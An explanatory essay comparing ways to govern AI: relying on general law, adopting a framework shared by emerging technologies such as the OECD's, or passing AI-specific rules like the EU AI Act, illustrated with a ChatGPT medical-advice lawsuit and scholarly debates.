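# Should AI Be Governed by General Emerging-Technology Frameworks or by Its Own Rules?

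## What it means to fold AI governance in or keep it separate

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is older than AI. For example, laws against racial discrimination by employers and deception by sellers apply whether or not they use AI. Other parts exist only because of AI. Governments have to decide how to mix the two. They can fold AI into existing law, fold it into a framework that covers several new technologies, or create rules and agencies for AI alone.

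The European Union and the United States both argued over this choice in 2026. The EU already had a law for AI, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. On 28 April 2026, talks on amending it broke down after twelve hours. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan attributes the failure to a single disagreement over whether AI inside medical devices, machinery, toys and cars should fall under the Act or only under the safety law for those products. Negotiators reached a compromise in May.

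The United States is still debating whether to start governing AI separately. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on existing industry regulators. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a new regulator for the most advanced models, funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic and Microsoft had also proposed new regulators, while Meta rejected review before release. By November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

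### The terms

General law applies whatever technology a person uses. It includes privacy law, liability law (which settles who pays for harm), consumer protection, discrimination law and criminal law. Most of its rules are technology-neutral, meaning that they govern conduct or effects without naming a particular technology. An AI-specific rule applies because a system is AI or a certain kind of AI. For example, a ban on deceiving customers is technology-neutral, while a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine is AI-specific.

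How many fields a law covers is separate from whether it is specific to AI. A horizontal law covers a technology in every sector, and a sectoral law governs one field, such as machinery or medical devices. The AI Act is horizontal and AI-specific. A sectoral law can be technology-neutral, like medical licensing law, or AI-specific, like the rule produced by the European compromise of May 2026. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery where it overlaps with the EU's machinery law, which will carry the health and safety requirements for AI.

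*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2024) sorts countries into two camps. The EU, Canada, Brazil and South Korea had passed or were drafting horizontal AI laws, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland regulated AI by its context of use. The camps disagree about a factual question, whether AI systems do harm for shared reasons. A horizontal law makes sense if such reasons exist, and the European Commission named five: opacity, complexity, autonomous behavior, unpredictable adaptation and dependence on data. The second camp holds that AI mostly reproduces problems each field already had, so each field's own law should deal with them.

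An emerging-technology framework is a single set of principles, procedures or institutions for governing several new technologies, such as AI, genome editing and neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity).

### Degrees of neutrality

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) finds three meanings of neutrality in European law. It can mean equal treatment, so that products that do the same job face the same rules whatever technology they use. It can mean durability, where legislators word a law so that it survives technical change. Or it can mean restraint, where the state does not pick which technology wins. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft for the project.

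Any law about AI singles out a technology, as Meyers and colleagues concede, but it can still apply regardless of the technique used. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers systems that follow formal logic, learn from labeled examples or learn by trial and error.

The same Act is much less neutral about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), so the presumption can apply to one model and not to another with equal abilities. A law that required a particular tool would be even less neutral. Google comes close to proposing one when it asks Congress to mandate watermarks like SynthID,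 its own system for marking AI-generated content.

Writing a law in terms of function does not guarantee neutrality either. The EU's 2002 telecoms law defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over networks. Yet some duties that bound telephone companies did not apply to internet services that did the same job. Meyers and colleagues describe this as a constant source of recrimination until a later code removed the distinction.

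### Principles, binding rules, institutions

"Folding AI in" can refer to principles, binding rules or institutions. Principles are broad commitments, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that are usually not directly enforceable. Binding rules create duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Institutions write and enforce the rules and supervise compliance. A government can fold AI in at one of these layers and keep it separate at another.

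A rule written for AI can apply a principle that isn't specific to AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) cites a US bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, that would prohibit the use or sale of discriminatory algorithmic decision systems. The principle comes from ordinary civil rights law, and only the rule is specific to AI. The White House recommendations call for separate rules but not a separate institution. They ask Congress for AI-specific duties, such as features that reduce the risk of self-harm on AI services likely to attract minors, and oppose a new rulemaking body. Britain did roughly the reverse. According to Park, it founded the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, in November 2023, while its policy remained to regulate AI according to the outcomes of particular applications.

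A new institution can also cover more than AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create one expert agency that would enforce safety testing, promote competition, protect data and prepare for future technologies. "Regulatory debt" is their term for what builds up when governments keep governing new industries with laws written for old ones.

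Arguments in this debate often use evidence about one layer to draw conclusions about another. For example, fairness is an old principle, but existing agencies may still lack people who can test a language model. If they do, the rules aren't necessarily wrong, since the agencies may only need engineers.

### Four arrangements

These choices combine into many possible systems, but four cover most of what people propose.

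One option is to rely on general law alone. Courts and regulators apply existing statutes to AI, often stretching them to cover things their drafters did not have in mind.

A second option is a common framework for emerging technologies, under which AI would go through the same procedures, or answer to the same body, as other new technologies with uncertain effects.

A third option is a comprehensive AI law, which sets binding AI-specific rules across all sectors while general law still applies. The AI Act is the leading example.

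Under the last approach, general law governs most uses of AI, and a narrow layer of special rules applies to the most advanced ("frontier") models or to a few grave hazards. Google's proposal takes this approach, as do recent state laws in California and New York, which require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits.

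### A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice

In July 2026 a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI became public. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. The four arrangements would treat such a case quite differently.

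Under general law alone, a person harmed by an AI product can sue the company afterward. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a complaint that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. Neither accusation requires a law about AI. General law can also be enforced before anyone is injured. Pennsylvania used its ordinary rules on medical practice to sue the maker of Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a character described as a doctor of psychiatry. The state could ask a court to stop the alleged conduct without an injured patient, but an official had to look for it,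 and the product was already on the market.

A common framework would change little for the pastor if it consisted only of principles, because he could not sue for a breach of them. If it came with an agency like the one Ramzanali and Lenhart propose, the developer would answer to that agency before release for failing to test the system or disclose the results. The pastor would still depend on liability law for compensation.

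Under a comprehensive law such as the AI Act, the duties of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, depend largely on what it built the system for. A chatbot sold as a medical device would normally count as high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and meet accuracy requirements before the sale, then report serious incidents afterward (though these duties will not bind AI inside regulated products until August 2028). A general chatbot that happens to give the same medical advice falls in a much lighter category, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The developer of the underlying model must provide some documentation and, if the model is above the "systemic risk" line, test it and report incidents. Meyers and colleagues see a gap because the model's developer has few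 duties to help when something goes seriously wrong in a use that is not high-risk, or with a model below the line. Compensation is again a matter for liability law.

A narrow AI layer would probably not affect the case. The regulator Google proposes would set standards for models that could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google would leave everyday chatbots to existing law, amended in places, with extra protection for minors. An adult with a blood clot would be back in the same court under the same general law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the obvious objection that whoever draws the line between frontier harms and familiar ones also decides which harms get special attention.

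### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether a rule applies before or after harm occurs depends partly on what lawmakers can know at the time. The Collingridge dilemma, described by David Collingridge in 1980, is that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

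The dilemma does not favor either side. General law tends to act late, on known harms, while AI-specific law tends to act early, on guesses. The AI Act shows how acting early can go wrong. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and organized it around particular uses of AI. When ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, the draft did not properly cover models without a particular use, so legislators added a second set of rules during negotiations. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

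Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, judges that without this addition the Act would have been badly out of date. Meyers and colleagues doubt that computing power, the measure the legislators chose, will remain useful, since developers keep finding ways to get strong abilities from smaller models. Both can be right, since widening the Act's scope was sensible even if the particular threshold becomes outdated. The usual remedy is to put goals in the statute and let a regulator revise the details, and the Commission has the power to change the threshold. Ojanen worries that this remedy shifts political decisions from elected legislators to officials and standards bodies.

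### Why general-purpose models strain rules about intended use

Product rules usually start from a purpose. The maker declares what the product is for, tests it for that use, and answers for foreseeable harm. AI built for a single task fits this approach well enough. For example, the developer of a system that predicts which borrowers will default can hold back some past loans from training, have the system predict their outcomes, and count the errors. The test has a clear target and clear limits, and others can repeat it.

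A general-purpose AI model does not start from such a task. Its developers train it largely to predict missing or next words in enormous amounts of text, and in the process it becomes able to do many things nobody trained it to do. The AI Act's definition stresses this generality and the fact that others can build the model into many different products. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples), give it standing instructions, or connect it to their own software. They can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, and without the developer knowing how they will use it.

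Wang and colleagues describe three resulting problems. First, evaluators have no specific use to test for, so they measure general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions. These scores are a weak guide to performance on a real task, especially after someone has adapted the model. Second, harm is harder to foresee, and courts generally limit liability to harm that a maker could foresee. The law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone, for example. Third, it is harder to tell who contributed what. US law on component parts holds a supplier liable if the part itself was defective or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it into the product. That works when the part remains distinct, but fine-tuning changes the model, so a court may struggle to separate the developer's contribution from the adapter's.

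None of this exempts general-purpose models from the law, but it does make cases longer and more expensive, which is a serious burden for an injured person with one lawyer. Product liability can hold everyone in the chain of sale responsible and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's duties.

The main question is whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Wang and colleagues favor regulating uses. A children's story, a legal brief and a drug schedule have almost nothing in common except the model that wrote them, so a rule aimed at the model can only target technical properties such as size and computing power, which have little bearing on any of the three. They would allow such technical criteria as a last resort, if technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe,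 plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Under that test, medical and liability law would probably continue to cover dangerous medical advice, while a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be a serious candidate for its own rules.

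## The case for relying on general law

Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, made an early version of this argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he told a conference of internet-law scholars that they did not have a field of their own. A law school could collect every case about horses, he said, including sales, kicks, racing licenses and veterinary care, but students would learn little about contracts or injuries because the cases have only horses in common. Even someone going into the horse trade would learn more from general courses on property, commerce and torts (wrongs for which the victim can sue).

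Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers could predict where technology was going. He expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be out of date in five years, if not five months. Courts still disagreed even about whether researchers could photocopy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on the question. He thought that legislators who had not settled the rules for photocopying would do no better with the internet, so they should first get copyright law right in general and then apply it online.

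Easterbrook did accept some new law. He was happy for Congress to clarify copyright if computer networks had made it unclear, and he wanted clearer property rights in internet domain names, which people were claiming on a first-come, first-served basis. Both changes would extend existing law to a new situation.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that a rule can apply online but no longer work there. He treats law as one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, prices and "architecture," the way a place is built. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop partly because the clerk can see that the customer is a child, but a website had no easy way to tell. A shopper would notice an employee following them around and writing down what they looked at, and could walk out, but online shops could do this without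 anyone noticing.

Online, the architecture is software, which people can rewrite. Lessig suggested that lawmakers could encourage browsers to signal to websites that a user is a minor without revealing the user's identity. This would keep the old aim of protecting children and restore the condition that the old law relied on. Easterbrook's main point still holds, since the aim comes from general law. But legislators have to check whether each rule depended on a fact that the technology has changed.

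### Harms and tools

Supporters of general law think the law should respond to what people do to each other, whatever tool they use. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has developed this idea for two decades. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), she observes that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. She thinks most new technologies leave no gap for lawmakers to fill.

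Sometimes a problem is specific to a technology. UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the Australian government from a research center in Sydney, gives the example of human reproductive cloning. Australia could not ban human clones, because identical twins are clones. People objected to particular techniques, so the government had to define and ban those techniques.

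The Hub argues that AI is different. It reviewed the harms that a government discussion paper linked to AI and found that none matched the paper's definition of AI. People fake photographs and spread lies without AI, and ordinary statistics can be as biased as machine learning. In Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, a program that followed fixed rules sent welfare recipients demands for money that many of them did not owe. A law covering only AI, as the discussion paper defined it, would not have helped them.

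In a later submission to the Australian Senate, UNSW Allens Hub (2024) also warned that rules about errors made by AI could increase the total number of errors. AI makes more mistakes than the alternative in some settings and fewer in others. If extra duties apply only to AI, organizations may stick with the alternative even where it makes more mistakes.

Critics also complain that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the definition in Colorado's AI law, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. It challenges readers to explain why a light switch would not fit that definition. A court could probably exclude the switch, since it does not infer anything, but would have more trouble separating AI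 from other software that helps people make decisions.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) go further in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They argue that people use "AI" for techniques, products, infrastructure and imagined future machines, often switching between these meanings without noticing. They conclude that if the term does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. This conclusion is too strong, because legislators write workable laws about vehicles and drugs, which are also mixed categories. A legal definition only has to pick out roughly the right cases for its purpose. The Hub's more modest claim that a definition of AI is useful when it matches the problem is more defensible.

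The Hub says governments could write special rules for a few uses of AI, including mass biometric identification, such as face recognition, and weapons that decide whom to kill. It also thinks people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine.

### Using general law or rewriting it

People who prefer general law disagree about whether existing law is enough. AEI opposes any AI regulation, whether by the states or by Congress. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published by the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm (2026) argues that AI is already covered by fraud, negligence, civil rights and antitrust law and by the rules against misleading investors. He would accept a new rule once legislators have named a danger and shown why current law falls short.

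The Hub thinks current law often falls short and wants to rewrite it. For example, Australian discrimination law lets an organization defend a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice is reasonable in the circumstances. A biased system might count as reasonable because it is useful overall. Organizations also have a reason to delete data on sex or race to avoid accusations of direct discrimination, but without that data they can't easily test whether their system treats groups differently. The Hub wants the law to specify what testing organizations must do when they use data to make decisions about people, whether they use AI or a spreadsheet.

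Australia's consumer law has a similar gap. It bans misleading conduct, but some website designs push people into purchases without misleading them. The Hub would extend the law to unfair manipulation, which predates AI, though AI makes it easier.

This second position requires legislators to rewrite discrimination, consumer, privacy and administrative law. That is much more work than passing one AI act, and each reform will meet its own opposition. A government that promises to rely on general law and then doesn't update it has in effect chosen the first position.

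### Why rules for general-purpose models tend to be shallow

General-purpose models strengthen the case for general law in some respects. Wang and colleagues list four differences between these models and AI built for one task: they are harder to test, responsibility for them is harder to trace, their uses are far more varied, and they raise legal questions that earlier AI mostly did not.

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly worried about systems that helped make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or which tenant to accept. Job applicants and prospective tenants both want a fair decision and an explanation, so one set of rules could sensibly cover both. Wang and colleagues think these shared concerns gave regulators a coherent basis for rules across many sectors.

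The Hub would disagree even here, because people also make unfair decisions using simple statistics or no computer. But both groups would accept a law on automated decisions that covered simple formulas as well as machine learning, and such a law would not need to define AI.

The uses of a general-purpose model have no such common thread. A rule that covers all of them has to ignore the details that make each one risky, which is why Wang and colleagues describe such rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." They look comprehensive but do little to prevent harm.

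Wang and colleagues give the example of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that the answer depends on who uses the model, what other companies build around it and what safeguards their organizations have.

This objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends a lot on how the employer uses it, but a tester doesn't need to know which product a model will end up in to find out whether it can explain how to make a pathogen more lethal.

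The new legal questions that AI raises also support relying on general law. General-purpose models produce text and images that may copy protected works or defame people, and criminals use voice-cloning tools for impersonation. The models may also make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Copyright lawyers have spent decades on tests that separate infringement from fair use, while weapons control specialists work from a precautionary principle, under which governments act before they are certain of the danger. Wang and colleagues worry that a single AI framework would erase these differences and leave out the people who know each field best.

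They recommend that regulators focus on uses, treat technical criteria as a last resort, and look beyond AI companies to the whole "risk chain," the steps by which an intention becomes a harm.

Lessig's point about architecture applies here too. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into genetic data and then into a living pathogen, which they must grow, test and release. Each step has barriers, such as missing knowledge, restricted materials or the need for a laboratory. Wang and colleagues ask regulators to list the barriers, work out which existing laws depend on them, and check whether AI weakens them. AI might combine several steps, speed up the work, or find a route that uses uncontrolled materials. If AI only spread knowledge, laws that restrict dangerous materials would probably still work, but a policy of removing sensitive methods from published papers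 would not.

### Evasion and aging

Rules that target one technology also give people a reason to switch to another. EU law on genetically modified crops targets those altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material in the laboratory. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which exposes plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. They can still sell crops with useful new traits, but these crops may be as risky as the ones the law covers, or riskier.

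AI developers could respond to computing thresholds in the same way. Wang and colleagues add that a threshold can wrongly exclude a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and include a climate model that needs a lot. They concede, though, that this problem comes from exact rules, which laws about a technology are only more likely to contain. A duty to stop image generators from producing sexual images of real people names a technology, but it could still apply after many changes in how the generators work. A general law full of precise numbers might become outdated sooner.

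*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, defends letting judges adapt general law case by case, arguing that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation brings biased enforcement and regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of its regulator). Chisholm agrees, arguing that thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than one central rulemaker. He gives drones as an example of a rule staying in place too long. US operators still need a waiver to fly a drone out of their sight, and a change proposed in 2025 had not taken effect by October 2026. Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek approval more easily than startups can.

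However, judges learn only from the disputes that reach them. A person turned down for a flat may never find out that software was involved, or may not be able to afford a lawyer. Companies can also settle awkward cases before a judge rules. Court decisions are therefore a slow and biased sample of what is going wrong, though they concern actual events.

### When special rules become exemptions

In 1996, the year Easterbrook published his lecture, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the American law professor Zephyr Teachout treats Section 230 as a warning. She argues that Congress put the internet in a category of its own and that this blocked ordinary negligence and product-liability claims for three decades. Technology investors and executives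 got used to this protection, and she believes that AI companies, which grew out of the same culture and often have the same investors, now expect similar treatment.

Teachout points out that AI companies have asked for a federal moratorium on state enforcement, a new agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law so that competitors can cooperate. She sees all three as ways to escape the law that applies to everyone else. Immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. An agency that regulates only AI would deal with only one industry, and she thinks companies can control a new regulator much more easily than an old one.

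Teachout instead wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection, so that an industry that captures the federal government still faces other enforcers. She and AEI both reject special treatment for AI, but she wants to strengthen existing law radically and then pass additional safety laws, while AEI wants no AI laws.

The comparison with Section 230 is an argument against only some AI laws. Section 230 removed liability, whereas the EU's AI Act adds duties and leaves general law in place. Teachout's warning applies when legislators trade existing law for new rules, for example by overriding state law. An AI-specific duty that leaves victims free to sue does not create an exemption, although the industry could still capture the agency that enforces it.

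### Governments that rely on existing law

Some governments have favored existing law for economic reasons as much as legal ones. In March 2026, for example, the White House advised Congress to leave AI to existing industry regulators. In 2024 the Hub described India as another such government. India was governing its digital systems through a mix of data protection, competition, consumer and sectoral law, and its policymakers saw technology as a way to create jobs and gain influence abroad.

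India's experience also shows that avoiding an AI law does not guarantee light regulation. The Hub reports that the government responded to false information online with stricter internet rules, more central power and more censorship. These measures failed to stop deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) that depicted political parties or were made by them.

### Harms that come before the lawsuit

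General law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable if a court can adequately compensate the victims with money, but it works poorly when the victims are dead or the damage exceeds everything the company responsible owns.

Teachout replies that liability has most of its effect before anyone sues, because investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous claims. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can stop the sale if it doesn't. If the company discloses that its product might kill huge numbers of people, investors will stay away and the product won't get built. She points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Information from lawsuits also led to new safety rules, such as those on seat belts.

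Cars and drugs are favorable examples because they hurt people often enough for courts and insurers to learn the dangers and their costs. Wang and colleagues note that catastrophic harms from AI have little or no history, so their probability is almost impossible to estimate. Shareholders also lose no more than they invested, so a disaster that bankrupts a company costs them the same as one ten times worse. They may therefore accept a small chance of either in return for a large profit.

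It is also unclear whether warnings deter investors. Teachout complains that AI companies keep announcing how dangerous their products could be. Luccioni and LaCroix think these announcements work as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilization seems very powerful and therefore valuable. Teachout could answer that investors are calm because the law has become too weak to frighten them, and she does say that Americans have weakened it. But then her mechanism depends on reforms that legislators have not yet made.

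Wang and colleagues accept that some harms need rules in advance. They compare the worst risks from AI to those of nuclear power, where governments control access to materials and set detailed safety procedures because a meltdown is too severe and irreversible to deal with afterward. They say the aim is sometimes to make a thing impossible rather than merely illegal. For example, image generators could be required to have filters that block sexual images of real people, since such images spread faster than anyone can remove them, although current filters don't always work.

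AEI makes no such concession. It calls the possibility of AI killing people tiny and grossly hyped. It predicts that laws like New York's will probably cause more deaths, by delaying useful inventions, than they prevent, but it doesn't estimate either number.

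## The case for one framework for all emerging technologies

Lawsuits come late, and a law written for one technology does little to regulate the next. Some policymakers and scholars therefore want governments to prepare earlier, with one set of principles and procedures for AI, neurotechnology, synthetic biology (engineering living things for useful purposes), quantum computing and later technologies.

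Supporters of a single framework argue that governments face the same problems with each new technology. The Collingridge dilemma recurs because officials have to decide while the technology's effects are uncertain. The technology develops faster than legislation and doesn't fit clearly within any one agency's remit. It also raises questions about fairness, privacy or human enhancement that safety regulators were not set up to answer, and the public usually gets a say only after the main choices have been made.

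Technologies also merge. Synthetic biologists now use large language models and laboratory robots, and the OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* finds that the combination raises problems of biosecurity, data supply and human oversight. This merging is a better argument for a common framework than speed or uncertainty. Separate regulators could learn to cope with uncertainty, but a biosafety agency and an AI agency might each see only part of a risk that comes from combining the two technologies.

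The list of shared problems can hide differences, however. In his 2023 presentation *An Anticipatory Framework for the Governance of Emerging Technology*, Winickoff called for a general framework with common tools but said that governance is not "one-size fits all." In his examples, AI is hard to govern because it changes quickly and its effects are unclear, while neurotechnology is hard to govern because it is difficult to fit into legal categories. Winickoff would adjust the response to how close a technology is to the market, what its risks are and how worried the public is.

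### The OECD Framework

Winickoff worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries that does research and agrees on international standards. The following year, the OECD published the general framework he had called for, the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has five elements.

The first is guiding values. Governments should start from values that liberal democracies share, such as human rights and safety, and hold public debates about what those values mean for a particular technology. They should then build the answers into research agendas, product design and regulation.

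The second is "strategic intelligence," in which officials scan for early signs of important technologies. They then use six criteria to judge how much concern each one deserves and whether it is ready for government action. They also assess possible futures with experts and the public. The Netherlands and Canada have done such scans for quantum technology, according to the news outlet Science|Business.

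Third, governments should involve researchers, companies and citizens early enough to influence what gets developed, without letting the loudest interests dominate. Fourth, they should keep regulation "agile" by reviewing rules repeatedly, coordinating agencies, and specifying results rather than methods. They should also try out rules in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision and regulators waive some requirements. Voluntary standards and codes of conduct can supplement the law. Fifth, countries should cooperate by agreeing on what counts as evidence and then developing common standards.

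Nearly all of this concerns how to make a decision. Two governments could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

The Framework is not binding, and the OECD classes it as a policy paper and describes it as a guide. At the April 2024 Paris meeting where it was presented, representatives of more than 50 countries and international organizations signed up to a declaration on science policy, according to the OECD (2024), but ministers only "welcomed" the Framework.

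The OECD has a stronger instrument, the Recommendation. It isn't legally binding either, but governments that adopt one make a political commitment, the OECD reviews how they carry it out, and new members must show that they comply. AI and neurotechnology have each had a Recommendation since 2019, so the OECD's rules for single technologies carry more weight than its general framework. The Framework may later contribute to new OECD legal instruments.

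The OECD also expects the Framework to do less in some fields than in others. The risks and benefits of quantum computing are still speculative, whereas companies are already industrializing synthetic biology. In health, biosafety and AI, which already have regulatory systems, the OECD says "governance may be more a question of filling gaps or coordination." It does not claim that the Framework makes AI-specific rules unnecessary.

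### Applying the Framework to AI and synthetic biology

The OECD has applied the Framework to AI. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sorts existing initiatives under the five elements, and most of them are specific to AI. Under guiding values it lists the OECD AI Principles, which combine general commitments, such as privacy, with AI-specific ones, such as explainability. Under strategic intelligence it lists a monitor of AI incidents and an expert group on AI futures. It also includes Spain's sandbox, which was set up to clarify the EU's AI Act.

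Norway's data protection authority runs a sandbox for AI projects that use personal data, so a general regulator is applying a shared method to AI. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which date from 1976, ask firms in any industry to look for harms that they or their business partners may cause. Perset and colleagues think this approach suits AI because it reaches investors, suppliers and users as well as developers.

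They also suggest that quantum technology and biotechnology could learn from AI governance. If so, a common framework would partly pass on lessons from the fields regulated first, and those fields needed their own rules before there were any lessons to share.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) published a study that used the Framework to compare how countries govern synthetic biology. It examined national strategies, funding, regulation, public consultation and expert advisory bodies. Governments were stating their values more openly, doing more foresight work, consulting more regularly, cooperating across borders and trying out sandboxes, which generally supplemented existing rules.

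The OECD found that many countries had included the principles in their strategies but had not fully built them into the policies meant to carry them out. Foresight work was fragmented, consultation was often occasional, and regulators' mandates still had gaps and overlaps. Countries already had many relevant policies, but these rarely worked together as a system.

This is evidence that coordination is a real problem, but much weaker evidence that the Framework solves it. The OECD sorted national policies into the Framework's own five categories, so the five matching trends it found are unsurprising, and governments might have adopted the same policies without the Framework. A better test would compare how quickly countries with and without these procedures noticed and dealt with a new risk.

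### A charter based on human dignity

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, led by scholars at Harvard, Arizona State University and the University of Wisconsin, wants a common framework of a different kind. Its organizing committee ended a summit near Boston in May 2025 by proposing a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* (2025) gives four principles for drafting it:

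1. Begin with questions of human dignity and the common good.
2. Reconsider current systems of innovation and how they distribute benefits and risks.
3. Widen the range of questions that people deliberate about.
4. Rethink the limits of research.

The committee was reacting to how people had discussed genome editing, the deliberate alteration of DNA in living cells. National science academies organized the first three international summits on the subject, in 2015, 2018 and 2023, which concentrated on scientific and technical issues, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*. The Center is an advocacy group that wants countries to forgo heritable genome editing, meaning changes that pass to future generations, so it had reason to welcome a change. At the 2025 summit, scientists gave a minority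 of the talks, and the other speakers included specialists in disability, religion and law.

*A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2025) asks governments to set aside a "science-and-technology first approach." Discussions that start from what a new technique can do tend to become discussions of whether it is safe, which leaves less room to ask who wanted it, who will benefit, and whether some research should go ahead at all.

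The OECD also starts from values, but it aims for responsible innovation and wants governments to help useful technologies spread. The Observatory is more willing to question the system that produces them. A single framework would have to favor one of these positions or use words vague enough to cover both.

Dignity is also more useful for governing some technologies than others. It bears directly on altering embryos or reading people's brain activity, but it helps less in deciding how banks should replace encryption that a quantum computer might break. Many AI disputes are likewise about more ordinary matters, such as who pays when software fails.

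### Committees to coordinate each technology

In 2015 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed institutions called "governance coordination committees" in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Their cautionary example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a tiny scale. In the United States in the 2000s, federal agencies, university centers, a think-tank project, industry partnerships and standards bodies worked on its risks, but nobody reconciled their advice.

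Each technology would get its own committee. The committee would collect existing rules and proposals, point out gaps and contradictions, bring the interested groups together and publish reliable information. If drones entered domestic airspace, for example, their committee could point out that the aviation regulator would not deal with privacy, and then work with companies and campaigners on a solution. Each committee would try voluntary measures first and propose laws only if such measures were impossible or insufficient. A joint council would let the committees compare experience and look for problems that involve more than one technology.

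This arrangement is looser than a single regulator because the technologies share only the template and the council. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) classifies the committees as a decentralized option for governing AI.

Marchant and Wallach admit that they have not settled where a committee would get its authority and money, or whom it would answer to. Their closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on industry members paying $50,000 a year. This made some campaign groups reluctant to join, and by 2015 the council was no longer active.

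A committee without legal powers also needs some way to get companies to follow voluntary rules. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) suggests using institutions that already have power. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company that breaks its own public promises as deceiving consumers. A court can use an industry standard to decide whether a company was careless. Insurers can refuse to cover firms that do not manage their risks, and governments can refuse to buy from them. Most of these methods depend on general law or ordinary contracts, and they work only if the voluntary standard is specific enough to show that a company broke it.

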